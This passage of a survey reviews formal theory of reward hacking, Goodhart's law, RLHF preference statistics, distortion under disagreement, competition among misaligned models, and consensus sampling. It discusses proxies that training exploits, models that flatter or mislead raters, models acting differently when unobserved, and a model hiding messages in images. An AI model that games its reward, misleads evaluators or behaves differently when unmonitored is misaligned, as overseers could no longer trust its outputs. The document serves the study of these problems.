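Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a NeurIPS paper, gave the first formal definition. A proxy is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite ways. One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, and the robot has three policies:

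| Policy | True reward | Proxy that pays for the attic | Proxy that pays for the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean everything | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The first proxy is hackable because switching from the bedroom and kitchen to the attic raises the proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1. The second proxy gives equal reward to two policies that the owner would rank differently, but it never reverses the owner's ranking of any pair, so it is unhackable on this set of policies.

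The second proxy becomes hackable if the robot can choose between actions at random. A robot that cleans everything one day in four and only the attic on other days gets an average proxy reward of 1.25, which is more than the 1 it would get for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen. But its average true reward is 1.5, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen would give it 2.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, with two exceptions, every proxy reward can be hacked if the set of policies includes every small variation on at least one of its members. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so the expected proxy and true rewards are both linear functions of these frequencies. Unless one of the functions is constant or both increase in exactly the same direction, some small change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The only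 unhackable proxies are therefore trivial ones, which value all policies equally, and equivalent ones, which rank all policies as the true reward does (a rescaled or shaped copy, for example). The result also holds for the set of near-optimal policies, because it too includes every small variation on some of its members.

A finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, allows other unhackable proxies. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. The first pair to change must tie before it reverses, and the reward at that point reverses no pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem, which fails if the policies' frequencies all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that ties them gives every policy the same value.

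Skalse and colleagues concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and that people should therefore test a policy before deploying it and limit either the available policies or the optimisation. But they called their definition "arguably too strict". It counts every case where the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders, however small the difference, and it includes policies that no training process would find. For example, the proxy for a robot learning to wash dishes is hackable if some policy solves climate change but leaves the dishes dirty, even though the robot is very unlikely to find that policy by accident.

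*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives the impossibility theorem from a more general theorem that also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of the world. For these agents, there may be no interesting safe case even when the set of policies is finite. The paper also has a more useful result that ignores small disagreements. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability of the next state. Then, over an effective horizon of up to 11 rounds, the model never rates one policy more than 1 unit of reward above another that is actually better by more than 1 unit. Making the model 100 times as accurate extends this horizon only to 101 rounds.

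### The geometry of Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, this often means that true reward first rises with proxy reward and then falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023; published at ICLR 2024) explains this geometrically.

In a simple example, a robot packs a parcel, checks one or idles in each round. The true reward is 1 for packing, 2 for checking and 0 for idling, but the proxy swaps the rewards for packing and checking. The robot's policies form a triangle whose corners are "always pack", "always check" and "always idle". It starts in the middle, choosing each action equally often, and earns an average true reward of 1 per round. The steepest way to raise the proxy is to replace idling with packing, until the robot packs two-thirds of the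 time and checks one-third. This raises the true reward to 1.33. The robot is now at an edge of the triangle and can raise the proxy further only by replacing checking with packing, which lowers the true reward until it is back to 1 when the robot always packs.

In larger MDPs, each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are the frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. These points form a polytope, and each reward function defines a direction in this space. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90° apart, training on the proxy from a point in the interior improves both at first. Whenever training reaches a new face of the polytope, it has to change direction, and the new direction may reduce the true reward.

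This suggests a rule for stopping early. Suppose the angle between proxy and true reward is known to be at most θ. If the path makes an angle ψ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward could be as large as ψ + θ, and true reward might fall once this exceeds 90°. The proxy's growth per unit of distance is proportional to cos ψ, so training should stop when that growth drops below sin θ times its maximum. In the parcel example, θ is 60° and sin θ is 0.87. Along the edge, the proxy grows at only half its initial rate, so the rule stops the robot at the edge, where true reward is highest on this path.

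Karwowski and colleagues tested about 30,000 combinations of small artificial MDPs and rewards, and found a rise followed by a fall in 19.3% of them. The rewards were random, so this figure doesn't measure how often proxies that people design will fail. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ might fall, even if almost all the others would keep rising. It also needs a correct upper limit on θ, which nobody can calculate without some access to the true reward. The method is therefore best suited to cases where avoiding a fall matters more than performance.

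### How a small error becomes a large regret

Developers usually judge a learned reward by its average error on a sample of data. Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues argued in 2025 that low error on the training data doesn't guarantee low regret after optimisation. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a simple model of this problem for language models.

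In a numerical example, 99% of a model's outputs are good, with a true reward of 0, and 1% are bad, with a true reward of −1. An automated judge correctly scores the good outputs 0 but scores the bad ones +1. Its mean squared error is only 0.04 because bad outputs are rare. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy against such a judge, a reward model fitted to human comparisons. It usually includes a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. Ideally, this training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(β × score) and rescales, where a larger β means a weaker penalty. At β = 10, the share of bad outputs rises from 1% to 99.6%.

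A more accurate judge helps surprisingly little. If one output in a million were bad instead of one in a hundred, the judge's error would be 10,000 times smaller, but the β needed to make half of all outputs bad would rise only from 4.6 to 13.8.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that regret is at most

(β/2) · C · (variance of the judge's error on the labelled data),

where C is roughly the largest factor by which an output can become more common after training than it was in those data. In the example, C is about 100 and the bound is about 20, although the actual regret, including the KL penalty, is about 1.5. The bound is therefore far too pessimistic here, but it identifies the problem: the labelled data contain few of the outputs that training will favour. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) has a similar bound with a different measure of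 coverage. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves that in the worst case, regret has to depend on both coverage and how badly the class of reward models fits the truth.

A developer can therefore do better by choosing different outputs to label. Dandapanthula and colleagues sample outputs that would become common after training against the judge or against some reward close to it. In one experiment, a model answered trivia questions after the user had voiced a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement. Optimisation raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's usual answers left the rate above 33%, while 256 labels from the new sampling method brought it down to 2.1%. The theory behind the method assumes that the true reward is within a known distance of the judge, which developers usually can't check.

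### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that Skalse's definition rules out nearly every proxy anyone would use. They require only that a proxy correlate positively with the true reward in the situations encountered by a base policy, such as typical human driving. They define reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earns. In their traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under typical driving, but cars optimised for average speed block the on-ramps to keep the motorway clear.

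Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the change in true reward. If training raises the proxy by G, with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, true reward changes by at least

(G − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions has moved from the base policy's. When r = 0.9 and G = 0.5, the theorem guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.07 if χ² is 1, but guarantees only that it falls by no more than 0.41 if χ² is 4. The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and an uncorrelated remainder, then assumes that training exploits the remainder as much as χ² permits. Training rarely does that, so the theorem can fail to certify policies that do improve true reward.

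The judge in the earlier example has a small average error, but its scores have a correlation of −1 with the true rewards, so it isn't a correlated proxy. A realistic judge would also rank ordinary outputs sensibly, which could keep the correlation high even if the judge overrated a few rare ones.

The theorem supports penalising movement away from the base policy, but with χ² instead of KL. If a policy moves entirely to outputs that had a one-in-a-hundred chance under the base policy, KL is 4.6 and χ² is 99. For one-in-a-million outputs, KL is only 13.8, while χ² is about a million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) discusses an extreme case, which Thomas Kwa and colleagues named "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024. If the proxy occasionally gives enormous scores, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score while KL stays close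 to zero. For example, if one output in a billion scores a million, producing it once in a thousand times adds 1,000 to the average score but raises KL by only 0.013. The paper proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence prevents this unlimited growth in the average score for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards.

The penalty should apply to the states a policy reaches as well as to its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, slightly lower insulin doses barely changed the actions but eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The base policy scored −72.6 and unrestricted optimisation scored −599. The best penalty on actions gave −73.4, while a χ² penalty on states and actions together gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two kinds of penalty are the same, and χ² scored only slightly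 better than KL, at 16.94 against 16.81. These figures all use the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues could identify only because they knew the true reward.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Most of these results concern a given proxy. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a designer would have to give a very capable agent at least D/p bits of information to make its proxy safe. The term p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer among those that an agent with an arbitrary goal would produce. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, so must describe many acceptable alternatives.

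How alarming the bound is depends on the numbers used. Suppose the threshold for safety is a reward of 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal earns about 0.01, and p is one in a million. The proxy then needs about 2.3 million bits, which is less than 300 kilobytes. The authors expect the real requirement to be prohibitive because describing a single outcome for an agent such as a coding agent might take terabytes. In their formula, that would mean an arbitrary goal earns a reward extremely close to zero.

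The theorem also assumes that learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other. This is a strong assumption, since people who object to one blackout will presumably object to the next. A second version lets similar outcomes share a reward, but rewards are still independent between groups. The paper also has a more hopeful result, "Goldilocks' Law". Under a mild condition, however few bits the designer can send, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation that together do better than the best policy chosen without any information.

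Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later argued, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), that regret is the wrong measure for catastrophes. Fluri and colleagues, for example, measure regret as the loss relative to the best policy, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. But an agent can fall far short of the best policy and still be useful. The worst policy is also a poor reference point, because it is what a malicious agent would choose, whereas the usual worry is about an agent indifferent to people's wishes. Marklund and colleagues instead measure how far an agent moves the world from the value it would have without the agent towards the value of a world unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase leaves the world slightly worse than it would be without the robot, which is bad but not catastrophic.

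### Who has built on this work

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, engages most closely with Skalse's theorems, correcting a proof and extending the theory. Other citations are less precise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with defining reward hacking as optimisation that lowers true performance, which is a stronger condition than the one they used, that two misranked policies exist. The work on Goodhart's law is less independent, since Skalse co-authored it.

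Laidlaw's definition has been easier to use in new methods. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxies are not hackable in Laidlaw's sense, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a robust training objective for correlated proxies.

Mainstream learning theorists have studied reward hacking more than they have used the existing theorems about it. Dandapanthula's paper, whose co-authors include Aaditya Ramdas of Stanford's statistics department, cites Skalse and Laidlaw as background, but its method relies on a classical result from data compression theory. Van Roy, who proved the entropy bound for bandits with Russo, likewise developed his own framework with Marklund and Infanger.

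## The statistics of learning from human comparisons after ChatGPT

The reward model in RLHF is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Psychologists and statisticians had studied pairwise choices since the 1920s, so learning theorists who turned to RLHF after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 already had a standard model of the data and many theorems about it.

### Comparisons before ChatGPT

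Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model in 1952. It gives every option a hidden score r and assumes that the odds of preferring one option to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If two replies score 2 and 1, people prefer the better one with probability e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. If they score 5 and 4, the probability is e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴), which is also 73%. Comparisons can therefore be used to estimate the difference between two scores but not their level. This ambiguity doesn't affect which policy is best, just as adding a constant to the reward doesn't in inverse reinforcement learning.

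Ranking theorists used the model to estimate the quality of each item in a fixed list, such as chess players, from the results of their matches. Others studied dueling bandits, in which the learner repeatedly picks two actions, sees only which one wins, and tries to keep its regret low. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups extended this work to problems with states, so some theorists were already analysing reinforcement learning from preferences before ChatGPT made it famous.

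Alignment researchers developed the version of learning from human comparisons that led to ChatGPT. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and four colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind fitted a reward model to people's choices between short video clips and used it to train deep reinforcement learning agents. OpenAI later applied the same method to language models.

### Estimating a reward from comparisons

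Two months after ChatGPT's release, *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) set out a theoretical framework for RLHF. All three authors worked at Berkeley, and Michael Jordan was already one of the best-known researchers in statistical machine learning.

These analyses treat each prompt as a separate round of a bandit problem. The score of a reply is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner must estimate the weights. In a language model, the features could be the numbers in its last layer. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 of these, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026). The usual estimator is maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable.

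Zhu and colleagues prove that after n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimator's error is at most on the order of

√((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

The error here is the root-mean-square mistake in the predicted score difference over the pairs that people compared. For 4,096 features, ignoring constants and δ, it takes about 410,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1 and about 41 million to reduce it to 0.01.

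The proof compares the curvature of the likelihood with the noise in the data. Each comparison makes the likelihood curve more sharply in the direction of the difference between the two replies' features. Noise in people's choices can tilt the curve only by an amount on the order of √(d/n), so its peak can't move far from the true weights. The argument generalises one that Nihar Shah and colleagues used for ranking in 2015. The error bound also includes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible scores, because the curve becomes almost flat when one reply nearly always wins.

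### When the greedy policy fails

A small average error over the compared pairs doesn't ensure low regret, as the work on reward hacking also found. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this with four actions, which one can think of as replies with or without flattery and good formatting:

| Reply | True score |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0 |
| Well formatted | 0.1 |
| Flattering | −1 |
| Flattering and well formatted | −0.9 |

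Suppose n − 1 of the n comparisons are between the two flattering replies, and the other is between one of them and the plain reply. The rater prefers flattery in that comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If this happens, maximum likelihood gives flattery a positive weight, and a policy that greedily picks the reply with the highest estimated score will flatter the user. The true score of its reply will be at least 1 below that of the best reply.

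More data of the same kind can't correct the mistake, because every further comparison is between two flattering replies. The expected loss therefore settles at about 0.27. The theorem gives a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1, although one step of the published proof assumes n is above 500.

The remedy is pessimism, as in Cohen and Hutter's agent. The learner scores each policy using the weights that rate it lowest among those compatible with the data. The data barely constrain the weight on flattery, so a very low weight remains possible and the learner avoids flattery. The effect of formatting is well established, so the learner picks the well-formatted reply. Zhu and colleagues credit the idea to offline reinforcement learning, the mainstream study of learning from a fixed set of data.

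The pessimistic policy loses at most on the order of Λ·√(d/n), where Λ measures how poorly the data cover the features of the best replies. Provably, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. In the example, Λ stays close to 1. If flattery had been good, Λ would have grown like √n, and the bound would not have shrunk as n grew. Pessimism thus protects the learner from unfamiliar bad replies but can't help it find unfamiliar good ones.

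For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, OpenAI had people rank several replies at once, then split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four replies became six comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also show that splitting rankings into pairs works, but that maximum likelihood on whole rankings is more accurate with enough data.

### Asking for new comparisons

Poor coverage is less of a problem if the learner can ask for comparisons during training. In the flattery example, it could have someone compare the flattering and plain replies again. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, 2024) gives an algorithm that deliberately generates informative replies, and proves that the algorithm reaches a nearly optimal policy even if the starting model rarely produces good replies.

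However, the bound on the number of comparisons still grew exponentially with the range of scores, as it had for earlier algorithms. Suppose a poor reference answer scores 0 and two better answers score 8 and 10. Against the reference answer, the answer scoring 8 loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the one scoring 10 about once in 22,000, so it takes thousands of comparisons to tell them apart. Comparing the two directly takes far fewer, because the higher-scoring answer wins 88% of the time.

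In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this fact to make the number of comparisons polynomial in the range R, answering an open question from Xie's paper. Their algorithm divides training into intervals. In each interval, it compares replies from the current policy with replies from a fixed opponent. The opponent is the policy from the end of the previous interval, so it improves as the policy does.

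The key lemma applies when a reply scores at most 1 more than the opponent's. If the best possible reply would beat the opponent more often than this reply does by a margin of m, then this reply scores at most 20·R·m below the best. With R = 10 and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the shortfall is at most 0.2. A weak opponent would not satisfy the lemma's condition, and comparisons with it would do little to show which good reply is best.

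### Is the KL penalty enough?

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. With a KL penalty of strength τ, RLHF ideally multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales, so one can work backwards from the policy to the scores:

r(a) − r(b) = τ·[ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − ln(π(b)/π₀(b))],

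where π is the trained policy and π₀ the original model. For example, if τ = 1 and training doubles the probability of one reply while halving that of another, the implied score difference is ln 4, which means that people should prefer the first reply 80% of the time. DPO adjusts the policy until such implied preferences fit the data.

Zhu and colleagues suggested that their analysis justified penalties that keep a policy close to the original model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that one such penalty, the KL penalty, is too weak to prevent over-optimisation, in which true quality falls as training continues. They ask whether this happens because the comparisons contain too little information or because the usual algorithms use that information poorly.

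Their answer depends on coverage, which they measure by the average of π(a)/π₀(a) over the replies that policy π gives. This coefficient equals one plus the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀. It is 100 for a policy that always gives a reply with probability one in a hundred under π₀, and a million for a policy that always gives a one-in-a-million reply. For algorithms without pessimism, the number of comparisons needed usually grows with the largest coefficient of any policy in the class. Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO so that it also penalises the chi-squared divergence, and prove that the number then depends only on the coefficient of the policy one wants to match. If that policy has a coefficient of 100 and the largest in the class is a million, the change could reduce the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 10,000.

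The usual algorithms were therefore wasting information. But the result holds only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The same paper proves that a guarantee of this kind is impossible for preferences that no set of scores can describe.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict both of these papers in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. In each round, their algorithm compares a reply from its current policy with one from the original model, refits its estimates by maximum likelihood, and uses them without pessimism or an exploration bonus. They prove that its regret over T rounds grows only like log T, whereas earlier analyses for general preferences gave √T. For a million rounds, log T is about 14 and √T is 1,000.

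The papers define regret differently, which resolves the conflict. Wu and colleagues subtract the KL penalty from the reward, so a policy that moves far from the original model scores badly even if its replies are excellent. With rewards between 0 and 1, the best policy by this standard can change a reply's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/τ). If τ = 1, a reply with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 2.7%. Samples from the original model therefore cover everything that the best policy would do. Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues measure true reward alone, so their best policy may favor replies that those samples don't cover.

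The same factor appears in the regret bound. If τ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. Ignoring other factors, the logarithmic bound for a million rounds is then around 300,000, far worse than 1,000. The theorem is most useful when the penalty is strong and training changes the model little.

### When no scores fit

Real preferences may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. When raters who disagree contribute to the same data, the data can show people preferring reply A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. No scores for the three replies can reproduce this cycle.

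Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in their ICML paper, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, that with unlimited data, the usual method finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, as measured by average KL divergence weighted by how often people compared each pair. The result therefore depends on which comparisons are collected. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the three replies get equal scores. If nobody compares A with C, the model fits the other two pairs perfectly but predicts that people will prefer A to C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%.

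They also describe a way to collect data that always fits the model. The preferred and rejected replies to each prompt come independently from two separate sources, such as a good generator and a bad one. A reply's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the good source's probability of producing it to the bad source's.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate how much harm a failure of the model does. Under the model, the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A between any three replies must add up to zero, but the log-odds in people's actual preferences need not. In the cycle, each is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, and they add up to 2.54. The average square of this sum over random triples of replies is the "triangle-curl", which is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Preferences can fail this test without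 a cycle. If people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 70% of the time, the ranking is consistent, but the model would require 84% for the last pair.

Their main theorem bounds the excess logistic loss, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. For the best possible scores, this loss is at most 1/24 of the triangle-curl, and at least δ²/6 times the triangle-curl if all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. When the three replies in the cycle are equally common, the triangle-curl is 1.44, so the bounds are about 0.02 and 0.06. The actual loss is 0.055. A larger network can't reduce this loss, because the preferences themselves cause it.

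Wills and colleagues also caution against relying too much on a good fit. DPO can raise the probability of a preferred reply relative to a rejected one while both become less likely, so accurate preference predictions don't by themselves mean better replies.

### Ratings or differences?

Some developers convert numerical ratings into pairs. *Pointwise or Pairwise* studies when this helps. Suppose a rater scores two answers to a hard question 3 and 4 out of 10, and two answers to an easy question 8 and 9. A model that predicts the ratings has to learn how hard each question is, even though difficulty doesn't affect which answer is better. The difference is 1 for both questions, so a model that predicts differences doesn't need to learn difficulty.

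When the learner chooses from a finite list of reward functions, the error bound for predicting ratings includes a term for such effects that doesn't shrink with more data. The bound for predicting differences has no such term. But when rewards are linear in known features, neither method is always better. Taking differences removes the bias but can make the estimates noisier, so using the ratings directly may be better if the bias is small enough. This may help explain mixed experimental results, such as those of Christiano and colleagues, who found in 2017 that neither method was consistently better on Atari games.

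### A subject for statisticians

By 2026, RLHF had become a research subject in statistics as well as machine learning. The tutorial survey by Liu and colleagues, who work in biostatistics, statistics and business, translates RLHF's vocabulary for statisticians. A prompt becomes a covariate, for example, and a reward becomes a latent utility. The survey cites three papers on learning from human feedback published in 2025 and 2026 in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, one of the field's leading journals, and another in *Operations Research*. Liu and colleagues have an interest in promoting the subject, since one of them, Will Wei Sun, co-wrote one of the statistics papers and all of them wrote the *Operations Research* paper. But journals of this rank don't usually publish work on a topic that their readers consider marginal.

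Much of this research applies classical statistics. For example, researchers use experimental design to decide which comparisons are worth paying for. For a given difference between the replies' features, the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one reply wins. An even match therefore provides about 25 times as much information as one that the better reply wins 99% of the time. Statisticians also calculate confidence intervals for learned rewards. This is harder than in ordinary ranking, because a language model keeps producing new replies to compare and the choice of comparisons often depends on the results of earlier ones.

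Some of this work builds directly on alignment research. Russell's group at Berkeley had studied how a learner should choose among human teachers of differing reliability. In many such models, a person is equally reliable on every subject. Liu and colleagues' method lets reliability vary with the type of prompt and chooses the question and the person together. This counts as uptake because researchers outside the original group extended the idea.

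### What the theory leaves out

The statistical theory of RLHF addresses several alignment concerns: the true reward is unknown, the learned estimate may be wrong in ways that training exploits, and people's choices may not fit any reward function. Liu and colleagues list error amplification during optimisation among the most important open problems, and call for methods that guarantee, with high confidence, that harmful replies stay rare.

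Traps are mostly absent from this work because a bandit has none. Zhu and colleagues extend their results to MDPs, but only those that reset after a fixed number of steps.

The true reward is also fixed in these models, so they cannot represent a chatbot gradually persuading its users to want something else. Kosoy, by contrast, deliberately chose to infer the user's goals as they were before the AI could influence them.

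The theorems also don't cover deception, because they bound average loss over prompts from a fixed distribution. A model could have a very low average loss and still behave badly on a rare kind of prompt, such as one that reveals nobody is checking.

For RLHF itself, the most serious omission is raters who can't judge what they see. The usual models treat raters' mistakes as noise, so the better reply still wins more than half the time, and we can identify it with enough data. But suppose a wrong proof looks more convincing than a correct one, and 60% of raters prefer it. Maximum likelihood will then score the wrong proof higher, and more comparisons will only make that estimate more precise. Pessimism doesn't help, because the data cover both proofs well. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the Bradley–Terry model is an assumption about how people turn their goals into choices, and no number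 of choices is enough to establish whether the scores are what people value.

Liu and colleagues do not discuss this problem, but they cite a related 2025 paper by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They cite it as evidence that training can produce replies that the reward model scores highly but people judge poorly. The paper is about the opposite danger, that people will judge bad replies favourably.

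These papers also cite little of the older theory of alignment. Wills and colleagues cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues but none of the theorems about AIXI, mentors or reward identifiability. The statistical survey cites neither the Christiano paper nor Skalse's 2022 work on reward hacking. Pukdee and colleagues cite both, but mention Skalse only in a remark that reward hacking remains a challenge.

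## Alignment questions that theorists framed in their own terms

Most statistical work on RLHF analyses a method that companies were already using. In 2025 several theorists instead chose their own alignment problems and modelled them with tools from voting theory, economics and cryptography. They did not start from Kosoy's agenda or AIXI.

### Average welfare when people disagree

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone has the same hidden scores. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead give each user their own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1. A user prefers reply x to reply y with probability

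σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))),

where a larger β means that users make fewer mistakes. The developer wants the highest average utility but sees only the comparisons. A method's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the one it achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data.

Suppose β = 5, and 19% of users are programmers who value a reply with code at 1 and one without code at 0. The other 81% value the reply without code at 0.1 and the one with code at 0. Programmers choose the reply with code 99% of the time, while the others choose the plain reply 62% of the time. The plain reply therefore wins 50.5% of all comparisons, so RLHF scores it higher, even though its average utility is 0.081 and that of the reply with code is 0.19. This happens because the programmers' preference is ten times as strong but moves their choices only four times as far from 50–50.

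More data can't always help. If programmers make up 19.9% of users, each reply wins half the time. With one reply that contains code and many that don't, every comparison is then a fair coin toss, and no algorithm can find the valuable reply. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many possible replies. For β = 5, this is 2.53. If users make several comparisons each, the bound still applies to any method that rarely picks a reply that loses to every other.

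Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Rémi Munos and colleagues, achieves this bound exactly. It searches for a policy whose replies win at least half the time, on average, against those of any permitted rival. One such rival is the policy with the highest average utility. A policy that wins half its comparisons against this rival may still have lower average utility, but the size of the gap is limited by how far the curve σ departs from a straight line. For β = 5, the curve's slope at the centre is 2.53 times its average slope out to a utility difference of 1.

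RLHF has a distortion of at least about β when β is large, which is twice the optimum. Limiting KL divergence from the original model can make it exponentially worse. In one construction with β = 10, one user in 2,200 values only reply B. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Nearly all comparisons involve C, and B beats C slightly more often than A does because of the few users who value B. RLHF therefore scores B above A. If the original model almost never produces C, RLHF under the KL limit can only choose between A and B, and it chooses B even though A's average utility is about 220 times as high.

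This case requires people to compare replies that the model would rarely give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the model's own replies, which is closer to common practice. The analysis also assumes that people's utilities can be compared on one scale, and a high average utility can still leave a minority badly served. With realistic noise, the best guarantee is fairly reassuring. It is 2.34 if users choose their least favourite reply over their favourite 1% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 4.6.

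NeurIPS published the paper in 2025. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) both cite it. *The Sign Estimator* also studies alignment when users' choices differ.

### Competition among misaligned models

A developer may also want something different from what its users want. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when a user can get the benefits of an aligned model even though every available model is misaligned.

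In their simplest general result, each company first commits to how its model will converse. The user works out which model would help most, talks only to that one, and then acts. Every company cares about the user's action, whether or not the user chose its model. The key assumption is that some weighted average of the companies' utilities, plus a constant, is within ε of the user's utility for every action and every state of the world. Under this assumption, in every Nash equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing only its own model, the user's utility is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned model would provide.

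One of their examples is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose three companies each make one drug. Each company wants good treatment as much as the doctor does, but gets an extra 0.3 in utility if the doctor prescribes its own drug. Whichever drug the doctor prescribes, the bonus averaged over the companies is 0.1, so the companies' average utility matches the doctor's up to a constant, and ε is zero.

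The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the doctor does worse in equilibrium than with an aligned model. Any company could release the aligned model, and the doctor would switch to it. Since no company gains by releasing it, each likes the equilibrium outcome at least as much as the outcome with the aligned model. Averaging the companies' utilities implies that the doctor does too, which contradicts the assumption.

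Competition removes only biases that cancel out. If the best treatment is sometimes no drug, an option to which no company gives a bonus, then ε is 0.05 with equal weights, and the guarantee allows the doctor to lose up to 0.1. The doctor must also be able to judge how useful each model is, which is difficult if the models have much more knowledge than the doctor.

In another version, the user consults all the models, reports honest beliefs in each round, and then chooses better actions more often than worse ones. This version needs an extra assumption about how the user's information overlaps with the models', and its explicit bound is very weak. With two possible actions and a 1% failure probability, the bound requires about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to reduce one of the error terms to 0.1.

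Collina and colleagues tested the key assumption by giving GPT-4.1-mini 100 rewordings of a prompt and having it judge 1,000 moral scenarios. Measured against the same model's judgments under the original prompt, the best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single version. For predicting people's film ratings, the reduction was about 71%, although a simple average did worse than the best single version. The theorem doesn't require knowing the right weights, but it does require the worst-case error to be small, and these experiments measured the average error.

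### Sampling only where models agree

Some harms are impossible to find by inspecting an AI's output. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking image so well that no feasible test of the image reveals it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore compare the probabilities that several models assign to the same output. They assume that s of the k models are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm works as follows:

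1. It picks a model at random and samples an output from it.
2. It computes the output's probability under every model. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
3. If it rejects the output, it tries again. After R rejections, it abstains.

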